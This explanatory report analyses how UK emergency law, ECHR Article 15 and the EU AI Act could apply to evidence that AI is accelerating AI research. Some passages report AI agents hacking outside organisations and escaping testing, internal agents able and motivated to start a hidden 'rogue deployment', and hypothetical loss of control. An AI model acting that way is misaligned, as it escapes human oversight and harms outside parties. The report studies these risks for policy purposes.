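# Emergency definitions and proportionality tests in UK and European law applied to AI

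## The three laws, who uses them and what they allow

Emergency law and risk regulation both let public authorities act against a danger before the damage is done, but only if the danger is of a certain kind, it is near enough or likely enough, and the response is proportionate. Roughly, a proportionate response must serve its aim, go no further than it needs to and not do more harm than it prevents.

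Some measurements suggest that AI progress is getting faster, in particular because AI systems now do part of AI research. Experts disagree about what this "acceleration evidence" means, and a government that waits for them to agree may act too late. Whether it could lawfully act sooner depends on the law it acts under. Three laws matter most in the UK and Europe. The UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary law. Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets a state depart from some human rights for a time. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission investigate an AI model and seek its restriction or withdrawal.

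Two of these laws are European, but they come from different organisations. The Convention is a treaty of the Council of Europe, a body of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. Its court is the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. The AI Act is EU law, and the EU has its own court, the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. The UK left the EU in 2020 but stayed in the Convention, so it is bound by the Convention but not by the AI Act.

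### Temporary law under the Civil Contingencies Act

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 replaced emergency legislation that dated from 1920. Part 1 deals with local planning by councils, emergency services and hospitals. Part 2, headed "Emergency powers", lets the government make emergency regulations, which are temporary laws that take effect without Parliament's prior approval.

The monarch formally makes the regulations by Order in Council, an order approved on ministers' advice. If arranging an Order would cause serious delay, a senior minister can make the regulations alone. An emergency must have occurred, be occurring or be about to occur. New provision must be necessary to deal with it, and the need must be urgent. The regulations must be appropriate and in due proportion to the emergency. The government calls these conditions the triple lock. Whoever makes the regulations must describe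 the emergency in a preface and declare there that the conditions are met.

Regulations under Part 2 can do almost anything that an Act of Parliament can do. They can ban specified activities, requisition or destroy property with or without compensation, order a person or body to perform a function, and change existing legislation. The statute's examples do not mention computing, but the power to ban "other specified activities" looks broad enough to cover a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model.

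The regulations cannot impose military service or ban strikes, and no offence they create can carry more than three months in prison. They cannot amend Part 2 itself or the Human Rights Act. They must also name the parts of the UK where they apply, so an order to stop training could apply to a data centre in Wales but not to one in Texas. This is a serious practical limit because American companies train many of the most advanced models.

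Regulations also lapse after 30 days at most. A minister must lay them before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and they lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. The two Houses can also amend them or end them early. Ministers may make new regulations when the old ones run out, so a halt could in theory last half a year. But the government would have to satisfy the same conditions again each month.

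Anyone affected by the regulations can ask the High Court, or in Scotland the Court of Session, to review them. Ministers must have regard to the importance of ensuring that Parliament and those courts can conduct proceedings about the regulations. The Act may change before anyone applies it to AI. The UK Government (2026), reporting on its Resilience Action Plan, said that it had launched a call for views on a coming review of the Act.

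### Convention rights and departures from them

The Convention lists rights that a state owes to everyone within its jurisdiction. Companies hold some of them, including the right to property. The Human Rights Act 1998 makes most of these rights enforceable in UK courts, and those it covers are known as Convention rights. Public authorities, including ministers, must not breach them. If an Act of Parliament breaches a Convention right, a UK court can declare the breach but cannot strike the Act down. Courts can quash subordinate legislation, which is made under powers given by an Act, and Part 2 treats emergency regulations as subordinate legislation even where they amend an Act.

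Many Convention rights are qualified, which means a state may restrict them without an emergency if the restriction is lawful, has a legitimate aim and is proportionate. Freedom of expression and respect for private life are qualified rights. The right to property works in broadly the same way, and a company would probably rely on it if a minister stopped its training run. Planning rules, product bans and taxes all interfere with property, and most of them are lawful.

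Other rights leave less room for exceptions. The right to liberty has a closed list of them, which does not normally include detaining people without trial because they might be dangerous. A state that wants to detain people on that ground has to derogate, which means formally and temporarily departing from the right. Article 15 allows this only in "war or other public emergency threatening the life of the nation", and only as far as the situation strictly requires. The departure must also be consistent with the state's other duties under international law. States can never derogate from some rights, including the prohibitions of torture and slavery, the rule against punishment without law, and the right to life except for deaths from lawful acts of war.

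The national government first decides whether to derogate, and it must keep the Secretary General of the Council of Europe informed of its measures and its reasons. In the UK, a Secretary of State also makes an order under the Human Rights Act that gives the derogation effect in domestic law. UK courts can review that order. A person who loses there can apply to the European Court of Human Rights, which gives national authorities a good deal of latitude, known as the margin of appreciation, in judging whether an emergency exists.

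According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023), however, the Court first asks whether the measure was justified under the ordinary terms of the right, and considers the derogation only if it was not. In an AI case, an order against a company's computers would mostly affect property, and a government that could defend the order as a proportionate restriction would not need to derogate.

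A government that derogates under Article 15 still needs another law to close a data centre or stop a company doing something, because Article 15 itself gives no such authority. In the UK that law could be Part 2. Whoever makes emergency regulations must declare them compatible with Convention rights, which the Human Rights Act defines subject to any derogation in force. A valid derogation would therefore widen what the regulations could lawfully contain, but it would not help ministers to satisfy the triple lock.

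### The Commission's powers over AI models

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a regulation, which means it applies directly in all 27 member states. Much of it concerns AI in particular uses, such as recruitment or medical devices. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The models behind well-known chatbots are examples.

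Providers, the companies that develop these models and put them on the market, have extra duties for the most capable ones. They must assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, ties that term to the models' "high-impact capabilities" and to large effects on the Union's market or on matters such as public health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control among these risks.

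The Commission alone enforces this chapter, mainly through its AI Office, and has been able to do so since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model and request measures from the provider. The strongest measures are in the current text of *Article 93* (European Commission), which allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that does not comply with such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that publishes a guide to the Act. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, counted these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over the most advanced AI.

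As a standing regulator, the Commission can use these powers without an emergency, and they do not lapse after a month. So far it has used the mildest of them, requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. In November, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic for further details about recent safety incidents. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

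The Commission can put such questions to American companies because the Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union" (wording reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A London company that sells access to its model in France has to comply, although the Act is not part of UK law.

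Because the Act is tied to the market, its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer's strongest model may spend months at this stage, and if AI is speeding up AI research, these unreleased models are presumably the first to do so. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that the cases raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

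A provider can challenge the Commission's binding decisions before the EU courts in Luxembourg. The General Court hears such cases first, with an appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice, and the judges can cancel, lower or raise a fine. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg has no role in these cases. The Commission cannot use Article 15, which is open only to states that have joined the Convention, and has to respect the EU's own Charter of Fundamental Rights instead.

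### Kind of harm, nearness and strength of evidence

Each of these laws raises three questions that are easy to confuse: what kind of harm counts, how likely or near it must be, and how strong the evidence must be. Suppose a dam's collapse would flood a valley, and careful measurements over ten years show that a slow leak will bring it down in about 2060. The evidence is strong, but the harm is far off. If an anonymous caller instead reports that the dam will give way tonight, the kind of harm is the same and it would be very near, but the evidence is poor.

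Disputes about AI mix the questions in the same way. Two researchers might agree that a system able to improve itself without human help could do enormous damage, and that it would arrive within a year or two if present trends are real. They might still disagree about the evidence, and in particular about whether the data show a trend at all. A minister who hears only that "experts disagree about the risk" cannot tell which part of the legal test the disagreement affects.

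The laws differ most visibly in the kind of harm they cover. Emergency regulations require a threat of serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security. Article 15 requires a threat to the life of the nation, which on its face is a much higher bar. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk is broader than either in one respect, since a significant impact on the EU market can be enough.

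The two emergency laws set similar limits on how far off an emergency can be. The Civil Contingencies Act covers an emergency that is "about to occur", and the European Court of Human Rights requires a danger that is actual or imminent. The AI Act has no such requirement. Its definition of systemic risk includes "reasonably foreseeable" negative effects, and it defines risk in general as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A very severe harm can therefore be a serious risk even when it is fairly unlikely, and the wording sets no date by which it must occur.

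The three laws provide the least detail on how strong the evidence must be. Part 2 requires the person making the regulations to be "satisfied" that the conditions hold, but it sets no standard of proof. How closely a court would examine that satisfaction is a separate matter. Article 15 sets no standard either, and the European Court of Human Rights looks mainly at the facts known when the state derogated. The AI Act comes closest to stating one. Before the Commission requests measures to reduce a systemic risk, an evaluation must have given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". That phrase does not appear in the line on restriction, withdrawal and recall, which relies on the general condition that the request be "necessary and appropriate".

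A further rule, in force since August 2026, allows interim measures in urgent cases on prima facie evidence, meaning evidence that is sufficient at first sight. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the rule, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the evidence must point to an infringement of the AI Act. Evidence that a model is dangerous would not be enough unless it also suggested that the provider had broken a rule.

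| Law | Who decides | Trigger wording | Strongest measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Contingencies Act 2004, Part 2 | The monarch on ministers' advice, or a senior minister if that would cause serious delay | An emergency "has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur", and the need for new provision is necessary and urgent | Temporary law with nearly the force of an Act of Parliament, for up to 30 days at a time |
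| European Convention on Human Rights, Article 15 | The national government | "War or other public emergency threatening the life of the nation" | Departure from some Convention rights; no power to act against anyone |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission | "Necessary and appropriate"; for risk-reduction measures, also "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk" | A request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, with fines for refusal |

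## What the evidence of accelerating AI progress shows and leaves uncertain

AI developers improve their models by using more computing power for training and by finding methods that produce a better model from the same computing power. To find these methods, people come up with ideas, write code, run experiments and decide which results to build into the next model. AI systems now do part of this work. If they speed it up, the next model arrives sooner, and because it is better at research, it may speed the work up again. Researchers call the full version of this loop, in which AI improves AI with little human help, recursive self-improvement.

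AI has to help researchers a great deal before overall AI progress speeds up much. In a personal essay, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, estimated what it would take to double a company's pace of progress. Better methods are only one source of progress, so they would have to arrive about two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra's simple model treats labour and computing power for experiments as equally important, so with computing power fixed, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Doubling that pace takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. After allowing for the easiest ideas running out, Cotra estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the labour, with wide uncertainty.

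A company whose researchers work several times faster may see a much smaller gain in its models. AI progress can keep accelerating itself only if each better model speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down, and no published measurement settles whether this happens. Evidence of acceleration therefore has to support three separate claims: that progress has sped up, that AI is the cause, and that the speed-up will continue. The public data support the first claim much better than the other two.

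### Task length and its doubling time

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and ran AI models on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the time experts need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take an expert an hour, and usually does better on shorter ones.

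The best model had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours and the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Progress is accelerating in the stricter sense only if the doubling time itself is shrinking, since a constant doubling time means steady exponential growth.

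The length of tasks that AI systems can complete seems to be doubling faster than before. METR's first set of tasks showed a doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. But METR has since changed the tasks, and it warned in January that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks (METR, 2026).

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, tested whether progress had sped up on four measures of ability, including the time horizon. It fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a curve that shoots up to infinity, and checked how well each one predicted later results. Three of the four measures showed a speed-up. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one two to three times as steep for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. This acceleration is real, but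 AI doing AI research need not have caused it, because a new training method can raise the pace once and leave it steady afterwards.

Estimates for the newest models are also rough. In January, human testers had timed only 5 of METR's 31 longest tasks, and METR estimated the times for the rest. Soon afterwards, it put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR has since added harder tasks.

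Errors of this kind affect the trend less than one might expect. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to include uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. Individual horizons could still be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not test whether METR used stronger people to time the harder tasks, which might also change the doubling time.

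A harder objection is that the tasks differ from research. Developers have made much of their recent progress with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Nobody can check a choice of research direction that way. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. However, they rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year before. So judgement is improving too, from a lower base, though METR expects the trend in judgement to remain hard to establish.

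### What companies measure inside their own laboratories

Company records come closer to the question because they cover research that the company wanted done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that, of the research tasks staff gave its AI agents that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% unaided in October, compared with 23% in March. Results varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved complex code for running finished models.

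OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* (September 2026) explains how the company calculates such success rates. An AI classifier judges whether an agent did what the researcher asked, and OpenAI excludes cases where the outcome is unclear. Staff also choose which tasks to give the agents. The success rate can therefore rise without any improvement in the agents if staff learn which tasks suit the agents, or stall while the agents improve if staff assign more ambitious tasks.

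The September figures show heavy use of AI and continued dependence on people. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Yet more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. Researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since January 2025, but the company had also acquired much more computing power. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures because the tasks hardest to automate become the bottleneck.

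The most direct estimate of acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. The published case rests on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

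Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The redactions cover METR's reasons for attributing the speed-up to AI. METR added that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Full access would therefore help but would not settle the question.

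The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may instead have come from a training method that reached it later than OpenAI. OpenAI's scores on the public index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. AI agents were then still too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. Another commentator, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the few published points and found that they also fit a one-off jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. Progress still accelerated under both readings, but they weaken the inference that AI caused all of the acceleration. The evidence that might answer them is in the redacted parts.

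Companies' own summaries are a poor substitute for outside access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models at the time posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish it. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

An experiment could separate the effect of AI from other changes in a laboratory. METR's *Notas de investigación*, the Spanish edition of its research notes, describes a first attempt from November. METR randomly assigned participants to an older or a newer Anthropic model and gave them eight hours to make the same training script run faster. The design is sound, though one fixed task is much narrower than a whole research programme.

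### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

A language model first learns by predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection, a stage called pretraining. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Loss is a useful measure because it does not depend on guesses about how long people take, and models do not max it out as they do a benchmark.

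But the steep part of the curve rests on a handful of models from one company over less than a year. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. On this account, the fall reflects a company catching up and should level off. The measurement may also be flawed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested the curve's shape could be an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

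Loss also misses the capability a model gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. That gain can be large. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives them capability scores of 127 and 149.

Model loss and capability indexes now show different trends for 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reported on a METR note of 5 December about why OpenAI's loss departs from its earlier trend while two capability indexes do not. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. If so, the indexes and the loss curve may both be accurate, and neither alone shows how fast AI is getting better at research.

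### Two forecasts from much the same evidence

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), all the authors thought it more likely than not that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research.

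The researcher Ege Erdil expected AI to progress more slowly in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, a rapid run of self-improvement, will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

These forecasts concern slightly different events, but they are more alike than their dates suggest. In both, runaway self-improvement is possible, and there is a substantial chance that the forecast is wrong. They differ mainly on what happens after the first speed-up. The AI Futures Project's dates make sense if a laboratory that now works twice as fast will soon work faster still. A median of 2040 makes sense only if the present speed-up is smaller than it looks, or if it is held back by limits such as scarce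 computing power for experiments or work that AI cannot yet do.

More data like this might narrow the disagreement without ending it, because each side can accept the measurements and still reject the other's extrapolation. Erdil's forecast gives a one-in-five chance within little more than two years, which is high for an event of this size, so it would be a mistake to find it reassuring.

### Illustration: two trends that look the same for seven months

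This example is invented, apart from the 3.6-month doubling time. One ability doubles every 3.6 months. Another doubles in 4.0 months, then 3.2, then 2.56, so each doubling takes a fifth less time than the one before. After 7.2 months, both have grown fourfold.

| Months from the start | Growth with a steady 3.6-month doubling | Growth with shrinking doubling times |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 2-fold | 1.9-fold |
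| 7.2 | 4-fold | 4-fold |
| 10.8 | 8-fold | 11-fold |
| 15.6 | 20-fold | 110-fold |
| 19.2 | 40-fold | 22,000-fold |

In the twelve months after the two trends meet, the steady one grows about tenfold and the one with shrinking doubling times grows about 5,500-fold. The example shows how much can depend on a difference that is too small to see at first, but the 5,500-fold figure is not a forecast. The shrinking doubling times add up to exactly 20 months, at which point the formula gives infinite growth, so in reality something would slow the trend before then.

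Measurement error makes the difference even harder to see. METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 had an upper bound 2.3 times its central value. In the example, the trends do not differ by that factor until shortly after month 13. If an observer waited for a gap that large, about half of the twelve months in which the trends diverge would have passed.

### Evidence files A, B and C

The three evidence files below are invented, because real evidence arrives piecemeal and changes weekly, which makes it awkward to test laws against. Each file includes everything in the one before it, and in all three, experts still disagree about whether progress will keep accelerating.

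File A consists of public trend data. Time horizons double every few months, one company's loss curve has steepened, and serious forecasters differ by more than a decade on when AI will be able to do all research. Nobody outside the companies can establish how much of the speed-up is due to AI. This is close to what is publicly known in December 2026.

File B adds two confidential items: a laboratory's records showing that AI does most of its research, and an evaluation that cannot rule out loss of control of its strongest system (people no longer being able to reliably stop or correct it). No harm has occurred. The records greatly strengthen the case that AI is driving progress. The evaluation is weaker evidence than it may sound, because it did not establish that the danger exists.

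Both items have partial real-world counterparts. METR has seen Anthropic's unredacted data. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human knowing.

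File C adds that an AI system has disrupted services outside the laboratory. This also has a recent parallel. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for about two weeks in July and August on its latest models intended for release, while it tightened security.

The disruption in File C proves that an AI system can cause harm outside a laboratory, and it makes further harm more credible. It is almost no evidence of whether AI progress is accelerating, since a badly secured system could do the same damage in a year when progress was slow. A legal test for present harm and one for future risk may therefore depend on different evidence in the same file.

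## What counts as an emergency under the Civil Contingencies Act

Ministers can make emergency regulations under the Act only if there is an emergency. Section 19 defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the UK or in a Part or region of it. War and terrorism also count if they threaten serious damage to the UK's security.

The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026) confirms that no government has ever made emergency regulations under Part 2, so no court has reviewed any. The meaning of "emergency" therefore has to be worked out from the Act's wording, the government's explanatory notes and what ministers told Parliament in 2004, when the Act was still a bill. The wording matters most, and UK courts rely on ministers' statements only in limited circumstances, chiefly where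 the wording is ambiguous and the statement is clear.

### The listed harms and their scale

An event or situation threatens human welfare only if it involves or may cause one of eight harms. These are loss of life, illness or injury, homelessness, damage to property, and disruption to supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel, to communications, to transport or to health services. The *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Explanatory Notes* (2004) describe the list as exhaustive, so any other harm counts only if it may lead to one of these.

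A Secretary of State can add to the list by order if both Houses of Parliament approve a draft. The power covers only the disruption of a "supply, system, facility or service". The Secretary of State could probably use it to add the failure of cloud computing, but not a general harm such as unemployment.

The Act's list covers consequences and leaves causes open. The minister Lord Bassam of Brighton gave this as a reason for not adding fire to the list (Hansard, *HL Deb 15 September 2004 vol 664 cc1206-41*, 2004). A fire matters under the Act because it kills people or damages property. The list does not mention AI either, but for the same reason this makes no difference.

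The damage must also be serious, a word the Act does not define further (Ready Scotland's *Definition of emergency*, official guidance for emergency planners). Baroness Scotland of Asthal, then a Home Office minister, told the Lords that a power cut affecting a few hundred people would not qualify, but a long one affecting millions might (Hansard's *HL Deb 09 November 2004 vol 666 cc843-76* (2004)).

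Cases between those extremes are open to much disagreement. In September 2000, protesters blockaded fuel depots, and health officials warned that staff might not be able to reach hospitals. Fiona Mactaggart, another Home Office minister, told a Commons committee that, of recent crises, this was the one most likely to have triggered such powers (TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 18* (2004)). Eight months later, Baroness Scotland told the Lords that the protests would not have met the definition (Hansard's *HL Deb 19 October 2004 vol 665 cc716-64* (2004)). Since two ministers from one department disagreed about a crisis that was already over, ministers could certainly disagree about a future one involving AI.

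Part 1 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* defines an emergency separately, in section 1, and this definition determines what local services must plan for. It lists the same harms as Part 2, but the threatened damage need only affect "a place in the United Kingdom". Under Part 2, it must affect the UK, one of its four Parts (England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland) or a region, of which England has nine. Lord Bassam said that Part 1 had to cover disasters such as the King's Cross fire, while Part 2 was for national emergencies (Hansard).

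A court would probably accept the ministers' explanation. Read literally, the two definitions are closer than the explanation suggests, because damage in a town is also damage in a region, but the change of wording would have little point if Part 2 covered every local disaster. If an AI system disabled one town's hospital, local services would have an emergency to deal with, but ministers probably could not make emergency regulations.

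The environmental part of the definition has a shorter list, covering contamination of land, water or air with biological, chemical or radioactive matter, and the disruption or destruction of plant or animal life. It could apply before anyone is harmed, for example if someone used an AI model to design a wheat disease.

The security part of the definition is the narrowest. The bill originally covered any event or situation that threatened national security, but on 14 October 2004 the Lords voted 33 to 21 for a government amendment that confined this part to war and terrorism (UK Parliament's *Civil Contingencies Bill* (2004)). The Act counts armed conflict as war and uses the Terrorism Act 2000's definition of terrorism, which generally requires the purpose of advancing a political, religious, racial or ideological cause.

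An AI system acting without human direction would not easily fit the Act's definition of a security emergency. A foreign state's theft of a powerful model would not meet that definition unless it were part of an armed conflict. In either case, ministers would have to show a threat to human welfare or the environment.

### How likely the damage must be

The Act sets no minimum probability. A situation need only "threaten" serious damage, and it is enough that it "may cause" one of the listed harms. Lord Hylton called "may cause" too loose and suggested "be reasonably foreseen to cause" instead (Hansard). He was speaking about Part 1, but Part 2 uses the same words, and Parliament kept them in both.

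Other peers tried to make the definition stricter by replacing "threatens serious damage to" with "seriously threatens". Viscount Goschen argued that the test should combine an event's likelihood with the damage it would do. If a minister multiplied the two, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths would count the same as a thousand certain deaths.

Baroness Scotland refused the change (Hansard). She said the government would assess both likelihood and consequences, but the consequences should ultimately trigger the powers. For example, people could debate how likely it was that there was a nuclear device, but doing nothing would be disastrous. She did accept that the judgement must be reasonable.

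Lord Lucas, who had proposed the amendment, objected that the rest of the triple lock would not correct for a remote threat. Ministers must compare their regulations with an "aspect or effect of the emergency", but Lucas argued that by then they are already assuming the disaster will happen. The final Act moved further from what he wanted. The security part of the definition said "seriously threatens" at the time of the debate, but in the Act as passed it too said "threatens serious damage".

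Ministers can probably act on an unlikely danger if it is grave enough, but not merely because nobody can rule it out. The words "may cause" only connect a situation to a kind of harm, and the situation must still threaten serious damage. In ordinary English, a threat is more than a gap in our knowledge, so a minister would need some positive reason to think the damage could happen, such as tests showing that an AI system has the dangerous capability.

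### Five AI cases

| Case | Listed harm | Does it meet the definition? |
|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack on the power supply | Disruption of energy, and probably of health services, transport and communications | Yes, if the power cut is wide and long enough |
| An AI model that helps someone make a pathogen | Loss of life, illness | Yes, if there is a release or a credible plot; less clear if the model merely has the ability |
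| A training run that might produce an uncontrollable system | Whatever the system might go on to do, such as disrupting energy supplies | Arguable |
| Mass job loss | None directly; homelessness or illness may follow | Usually not |
| A breakthrough in a foreign laboratory | Whatever harm could reach the UK | Only if it threatens serious damage in the UK |

The cyberattack is the easiest case, because ministers would not have to know who was responsible, or even whether it was a person or an AI system. Attacks on data are less straightforward. Lord Lucas asked what would happen if a terrorist destroyed the benefits department's records without disrupting any communications. Lord Bassam replied that losing the data would not itself be an emergency, but could become one if it stopped benefit payments, which are a supply of money (Hansard).

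In the pathogen example, whether there is an emergency depends largely on what ministers identify as the threatening situation. If the police learn that a group is using a model to prepare an attack, the group's activity clearly threatens loss of life. The case for an emergency is weaker if a model could give such help but its developer guards it closely. Publishing the same model for anyone to download would strengthen the case, because the danger would no longer depend on one known group or on the developer's security.

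The training run is a harder case because the dangerous system does not yet exist and may never exist. Whoever makes emergency regulations must also state the nature of the emergency, and "loss of control" is not on the Act's list of harms. Ministers would have to explain what an uncontrolled system might do, such as break into the computers that run the electricity grid. Evidence that AI progress is accelerating might show that such abilities will arrive sooner, but ministers would still have to give that explanation.

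Mass job loss could do great damage without being an emergency under the Act. The draft bill included threats to "political, administrative and economic stability", but the government removed those words after a parliamentary committee examined it (Hansard). The Act does cover disruption of "a supply of money", but Lord Bassam's examples were of people who could not get at their money because banks' computers or the benefits system had failed, not of people who had lost their wages.

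The same parliamentary committee had wanted the definition to cover serious indirect threats, such as a collapse of the money supply that led to riots and a widespread loss of services (TheyWorkForYou). If unemployment rose so fast that the benefits system broke down or large numbers of people were about to lose their homes, the resulting situation could still qualify. A gradual rise in unemployment over several years almost certainly would not qualify.

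Section 19(6) allows the event or situation to be outside the UK, but it must still threaten damage in the UK or part of it. If a foreign laboratory lost control of a system that could copy itself across the internet, the case would resemble an epidemic that starts abroad. A laboratory's discovery of a much faster way to train models would not by itself be an emergency in the UK, even if it alarmed the government. Emergency regulations could deal only with the effects in the UK.

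### Whether a trend can be a situation

"Situation" is broader than "event" and naturally covers a lasting state of affairs. Parliament came closest to discussing an accelerating trend when Lord Avebury described the "progressive and accelerating loss of biodiversity" as a situation that threatened severe damage to human welfare and the environment, though he thought emergency regulations would be the wrong response (Hansard).

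The minister, Baroness Scotland, agreed that the current threat to biodiversity should not trigger the powers, saying that using them would be neither necessary nor proportionate. She did not argue that a gradual process fell outside the definition. This suggests that a trend can count as a "situation" under the Act, although the dispute was about something else.

For AI, the situation that might threaten serious damage is one in which companies use AI systems to build more capable ones and cannot reliably control the results. Ministers would have to distinguish this situation from faster improvement in test results, which is not itself a threat but would help to show that the situation exists or is getting worse. They would also need evidence of how the situation could lead to a harm listed in the Act.

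### Two readings of "about to occur"

Under section 21(2), ministers must also be satisfied that an emergency "has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur". This timing condition can be read in two ways. On the "situation reading", the condition is met once the threatening situation exists, even if the damage would come much later. On the "damage reading", the serious damage must be under way or close.

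Suppose a developer in Wales plans to start a three-month training run on 1 March. Government scientists have good reason to think the resulting system could escape human control, and they expect any serious damage to come at least a year after the run ends. On the situation reading, an emergency is about to occur in late February and is occurring from 1 March. On the damage reading, there is no emergency until after the run has ended, when it is too late to stop it.

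The Act's wording favours treating the threatening situation, rather than the resulting damage, as the emergency. Section 19 defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens damage, so the timing requirement in section 21(2) applies to that event or situation, not to the damage. Emergency regulations may also be aimed at "preventing" an effect of the emergency, which makes most sense if the emergency can come before its effects.

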